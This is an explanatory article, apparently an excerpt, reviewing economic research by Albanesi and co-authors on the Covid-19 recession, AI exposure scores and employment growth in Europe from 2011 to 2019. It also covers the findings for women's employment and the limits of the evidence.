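The records can't fully separate the effects of occupation and childcare. A mother who loses a restaurant job while her children's school is closed may not look for another one. The survey counts her as outside the labour force, so she appears to have chosen to leave, although her employer cut the job first. The timing leaves little doubt that the pandemic caused the overall fall in employment, but how much of the fall was due to each cause is less certain.

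Albanesi and Kim also warned that automation could slow the recovery of the worst-hit service jobs. A restaurant that installs ordering screens while short of staff may need fewer waiters later, and women would bear much of the loss. This forecast could not be tested with data from 2020 and early 2021. By 2023 a record share of American women aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work, so automation had not prevented an overall recovery, though it may still have reduced employment in some occupations.

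## AI exposure and employment in Europe

Albanesi has written two papers on AI and employment with the same four economists in Europe. They studied whether employment grew or shrank between 2011 and 2019 in the occupations that AI could affect most. On average, it grew slightly faster in these occupations than in others, and the link between AI exposure and employment growth was stronger for women than for workers as a whole. Neither paper shows that AI caused the faster growth, and the data end three years before ChatGPT appeared.

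### How the project developed

Albanesi held her fellowship at the ECB in mid-2019. Ana Lamo, one of her four co-authors, had joined the bank in 1999 and moved to its research directorate in 2002, according to her ECB profile. These dates don't show whether the project began during Albanesi's visit. António Dias da Silva also works at the ECB, on labour markets and the supply side of the economy. Juan F. Jimeno is at the Banco de España, and Alena Wabitsch was then at the University of Oxford.

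Two of the five had already written about automation. Jimeno published an article with Henrique Basso in 2021 on the economic effects of automation and ageing populations, and Albanesi had raised the subject in her study with Kim of the Covid-19 recession.

The five had a paper to present by November 2022, when the ECB and CEPR held a workshop in Frankfurt. The programme, the ECB's *Towards a new labour market?* (2022), lists Jimeno as the speaker and Marta Golin of the University of Zürich as the discussant. Lamo helped to organise the workshop, and Şahin, Albanesi's co-author on the gender unemployment gap, gave a keynote speech the evening before Jimeno's talk. The project predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released eight days after the talk.

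Several institutions issued the paper in their working paper series in 2023. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2023) summarised it for general readers that November in *Reports of AI ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*. The panel of *Economic Policy*, a journal that has economists debate papers before it publishes them, considered the paper in April 2024. Jimeno presented it at a conference on AI in Madrid in October 2024, according to Albanesi and colleagues' slides. *Economic Policy* published the article in January 2025.

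### Theories of technology and jobs

Economists have two main theories of how computers changed work. According to the theory of skill-biased technological change, new technology raises demand for educated workers relative to others. This fits the rise in wage inequality that began in the late 1970s. According to routinisation theory, computers take over routine tasks, which are common in middle-paid jobs. This accounts for the pattern from the early 1990s, when many of the jobs that disappeared were in the middle of the pay scale and demand grew for workers at the top and bottom.

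AI does not fit either theory easily, because it can do non-routine work that used to require an educated person, such as giving medical advice or writing code. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues therefore did not assume in *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (2024) that AI would help educated workers.

Albanesi and her coauthors start from a model in which each occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines do some tasks alone, and people and machines do the rest together. If an accountant's firm buys a program that reads invoices, the program replaces her in data entry (the displacement effect). It also lets her serve more clients in the same time, which makes her more valuable to the firm (the productivity effect). If accounts become cheap enough, small businesses that used to manage without an accountant may hire one, and demand for her work rises again (the reinstatement effect). The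 model does not predict which effect will be largest.

### Two measures of exposure

To gauge which occupations AI could affect, Albanesi and her co-authors used two existing exposure scores, which estimate how much an occupation's tasks or required abilities overlap with what AI can do. Neither score measures whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their score on workers' abilities. They took records of AI progress between 2010 and 2015 in areas such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, then surveyed people online about which of 52 human abilities each area was related to. An occupation scores highly if it relies heavily on abilities related to the areas where AI improved most.

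Michael Webb looked for pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "classify data" or "recognise image", that appear in both AI patents and lists of an occupation's tasks. He built a separate score for ordinary software, which follows instructions a person wrote in advance.

The two AI scores produce very different rankings.

| Score | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Felten | Mathematicians and statisticians; finance professionals; software developers | Cleaners; manufacturing labourers; building and housekeeping supervisors |
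| Webb | Livestock farmers; production managers in agriculture, forestry and fisheries; mixed crop and livestock farmers | University teachers; waiters and bartenders; street and market sellers |

Physical and earth scientists are the only occupation in the top five on both AI scores. The November 2024 draft still calls the overall rankings "quite similar" and cites a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. This seems to be a mistake, because the draft's table gives 0.64 as the correlation between Webb's AI score and his software score, and only 0.20 as the correlation between the two AI scores.

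Albanesi and her co-authors see an advantage in using scores that capture different aspects of AI, and a result that appears with both is less likely to be a quirk of one method. But the two scores have so little in common that they cannot both closely track where employers were actually using AI.

### Jobs in exposed occupations

The employment data come from the European Union's Labour Force Survey and cover 15 euro area countries and the United Kingdom. They start in 2011 because the international classification of occupations changed that year. Albanesi and her co-authors divided each country's workers into cells by occupation and six broad sectors, so finance professionals in Spanish manufacturing, for example, are one cell. The analysis has 6,767 cells with the Webb score and 5,766 with the Felten score, which covers fewer occupations.

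They then estimated this equation:

y = α + βX + ε

Here y is the percentage change in a cell's share of national employment from 2011 to 2019. X is the cell's exposure rank, from 1 to 100, weighted so that a rank of 90 means 10 per cent of workers are in more exposed cells. The term α allows for differences between sectors and countries, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The main estimate, β, is the extra growth associated with a one-point increase in rank.

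The estimate of β is 0.104 with the Webb score and 0.174 with the Felten score. A move of 25 centiles therefore gives an increase of 2.6 per cent (0.104 × 25) or 4.35 per cent (0.174 × 25), which the paper reports as 4.3. These are percentages of a cell's share, not percentage points. If a cell at the 25th centile employs 1 per cent of a country's workers throughout, a similar cell at the 50th centile that also began at 1 per cent would employ about 1.03 or 1.04 per cent by 2019.

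That is a small difference over eight years, though too large to be chance. Simpler comparisons are less clear. On the Felten score, the most exposed third of occupations grew from 27.5 to 29.4 per cent of employment. On the Webb score, the most exposed third grew only from 22.5 to 23.1 per cent, and the 40 least exposed occupations gained more than the 40 most exposed.

The averages also combine groups of occupations with very different results. The table converts Albanesi and colleagues' estimates into the change in employment share for a move of 25 centiles.

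| Occupations included | Webb score | Felten score |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| Youngest third, by workers' average age | +5.3% | +5.5% |
| Middle third by age | +2.7% | +3.3% |
| Oldest third | +0.4%* | +3.6% |
| Least educated third | −0.2%* | −2.2%* |
| Middle third by education | −0.7%* | −1.7%* |
| Most educated third | +3.1% | +6.6% |
| All except professionals | +0.3%* | +1.3%* |

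\* Not statistically different from zero.

The last row excludes professionals, a broad group in the international classification that includes doctors, teachers, engineers, lawyers and software developers. Without them, the link between exposure and employment almost disappears on the Webb score and is too weak to distinguish from chance on the Felten score. The main finding is therefore largely about professional jobs.

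Albanesi and her co-authors take this as support for skill-biased technological change, with AI raising demand for educated people. But professional employment could have grown for other reasons. Ageing populations need more doctors and nurses, for example, and more young Europeans were graduating from university. In *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (2024), a set of slides discussing the paper, Maximilian Freier of the ECB recommends testing such rival explanations. He credits ChatGPT with part of the slides' text.

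In the paper, exposure to ordinary software had no significant link with employment overall, so the growth was not common to every occupation exposed to new technology. But this comparison cannot rule out a general rise in professional work, because software exposure is highest in jobs held by less educated people.

### Why pay did not rise

Pay did not visibly rise in exposed occupations, as it should have if employers wanted more people in them. With the Webb score, exposure had no link with an occupation's position in the national pay ranking. With the Felten score, a 25-centile rise in exposure went with a fall of about a third of a place in a ranking of 100. In a discussion the journal printed after the article, Jan Stuhler (2025) called the missing wage growth perhaps surprising.

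The data may be part of the reason, since the survey reports pay only in tenths of the national distribution and would miss many modest rises. Another possible reason is collective bargaining, which keeps relative pay stable in much of Europe, so employers who want more of one kind of worker may hire more of them without raising their pay. A larger supply of graduates in the relevant subjects would also hold pay down, but Albanesi and her co-authors found no support for this in university enrolments. When they adjusted for changes in workers' age, education and sex, the small fall on the Felten score shrank by more than half and was no longer significant.

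The wage results weaken the case for skill-biased technological change. By the criteria the paper sets out in advance, AI complements workers if jobs and pay both rise with exposure, and displaces them if both fall. A mixed result, such as more jobs at unchanged pay, fits reinstatement, in which new tasks replace some that disappear. The overall result is mixed. Jobs and pay both rose significantly only in the most educated third, and only on the Webb score.

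### Differences between countries

The link between exposure and employment was positive in most of the 16 countries but varied widely in size. It was strongest in Luxembourg and Estonia on the Webb score, and in Portugal and the Netherlands on the Felten score. Greece's was slightly negative on the Webb score, though not significantly so. Germany's was below average on the Webb score and above average on the Felten score.

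Albanesi and her co-authors compared these estimates with features of each economy. The link tended to be stronger where digital technology was more widespread and school test results were better, and weaker where governments regulated product markets more tightly or made it harder to dismiss workers. This pattern is consistent with AI spreading faster in flexible, well-educated economies.

The evidence for it is weak, though. With only 16 countries, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and most of these are well below that. The correlations also changed between versions of the paper. In Albanesi and colleagues' April 2024 draft, the correlation with the European Commission's index of digital progress was 0.40 for the Webb estimates and 0.42 for the Felten estimates. In the November version, these were 0.53 and 0.17.

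### Women's employment

In the second paper, *AI and Women's Employment in Europe*, Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025) extended this work to women's employment, a long-standing interest of Albanesi's. They used the same countries, years and exposure scores. For each cell, they calculated the number of women as a share of the country's total employment and measured how much that share changed. The share can rise because an occupation grows, even if its mix of men and women stays the same.

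Moving 10 centiles up the exposure ranking was associated with a rise in women's employment of 2.2 per cent on the Webb score and 2.9 per cent on the Felten score. For all workers, the figures were 1.0 and 1.7 per cent, so women's employment rose more steeply with exposure than men's. The link also depended less on professional occupations than in the earlier paper.

Whether women are more exposed to AI than men depends on the score used. On the Webb score, women held 77 per cent of jobs in the least exposed tenth of the ranking in 2011 and 25 per cent in the most exposed tenth. On the Felten score, their share was highest, at about half, in occupations with fairly high exposure. Yet on both scores, women's employment grew in exposed occupations.

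A general rise in women's labour force participation could explain the result instead. The European average rose from 70.7 per cent in 2011 to 74.9 per cent in 2019, and participation rose faster where it had been low. If so, the link with AI exposure should be strongest in countries such as Italy, where only 55 per cent of women were in the labour force in 2011.

Albanesi and her co-authors found a stronger link between AI exposure and employment where women's participation was high relative to men's. There, a move of 10 centiles went with increases of 2.6 per cent (Webb) and 3.6 per cent (Felten), compared with 1.6 and 1.9 per cent where participation was low. The difference on the Webb score could be due to chance, but neither score supports the alternative explanation. The link was also stronger in countries where women's education had risen faster relative to men's, at 2.7 and 3.4 per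 cent.

Albanesi and her coauthors suggest that women with more work experience and stronger attachment to the labour force are better able to avoid losing out to AI. This resembles Albanesi and Şahin's account of the gender unemployment gap. But the paper compares groups of countries and does not follow individual women, so it cannot show that experience protected them.

Albanesi made a similar argument in October 2025 in Yanatma's Euronews article *Will AI create a gender trap for women in the workplace*. She said that the automation of the 1990s threatened many jobs that women held, but women fared better than men because they had more education and could move into more skilled work. She expected women's education to "temper the potentially negative impact" of AI as well.

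Marguerita Lane, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was more cautious in the same article. Women hold most clerical jobs, which generative AI may put at particular risk, and few of the jobs developing AI. In an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing, workers who used AI were more likely to be men. The two views are compatible, because women could gain on average even if those in clerical jobs lose work. That gain could come from graduates, so Albanesi's argument is less reassuring for women without a degree.

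### Limits of the evidence

Both papers measure shares of employment, and an occupation group's share can rise while its number of jobs falls. In an economy with 100 jobs, 25 of them in highly exposed occupations, the exposed share would rise from 25 to almost 27 per cent if total employment fell to 90 and exposed employment to 24, even though both exposed and other occupations had lost jobs. The 2024 draft says at one point that its results support the idea that AI would not reduce total employment in Europe. Elsewhere it correctly describes the analysis as "silent on effects of AI on aggregate employment and wages".

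The distinction helps reconcile the European findings with less favourable ones from the United States. Alessandra Bonfiglioli and co-authors found that AI adoption reduced total employment in American local labour markets, especially for low-skilled and production workers. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors found that workplaces more exposed to AI cut hiring for non-AI jobs, but found no clear effect on whole occupations. Professionals could have gained a larger share of employment in either case.

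Albanesi and her co-authors do not claim that AI caused the changes they found. They think only tightly controlled studies of individual firms could establish that. Because both scores rely on US job descriptions, they had to assume that European jobs involve the same tasks as American ones. The advantage of using US descriptions is that changes in European employment can hardly have influenced the scores, but something other than AI could still have driven the growth of exposed occupations.

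Each score also treats AI as a single technology. In *Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare the titles of patents filed between 2012 and 2021, and sorted the patents into 40 groups of digital technologies. Researchers can then examine which technologies are associated with job growth and which with job losses, a difference that a single score would average out.

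The most serious limit today is that the data predate the general use of tools that write text and computer code. The Felten score reflects AI progress up to 2015, and the employment data stop in 2019. By 2025 about a third of people in the European Union were using generative AI, according to the European Policy Centre's *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, published in March 2026. Evidence of how this has affected jobs is still scarce. The Parliament Magazine's *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* describes researchers turning to fictional scenarios for lack of concrete data.

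Some employers have already announced job cuts. Freier cites the Italian bank BPER, which said in October 2024 that it would reduce its workforce by about 2,000, or 10 per cent, by the end of 2027 as AI made its work more efficient. One bank's plan is weak evidence about Europe as a whole. But finance professionals have the second-highest Felten score of any occupation, and this kind of exposure could lead to job losses in the 2020s even though it was associated with job growth in the 2010s.
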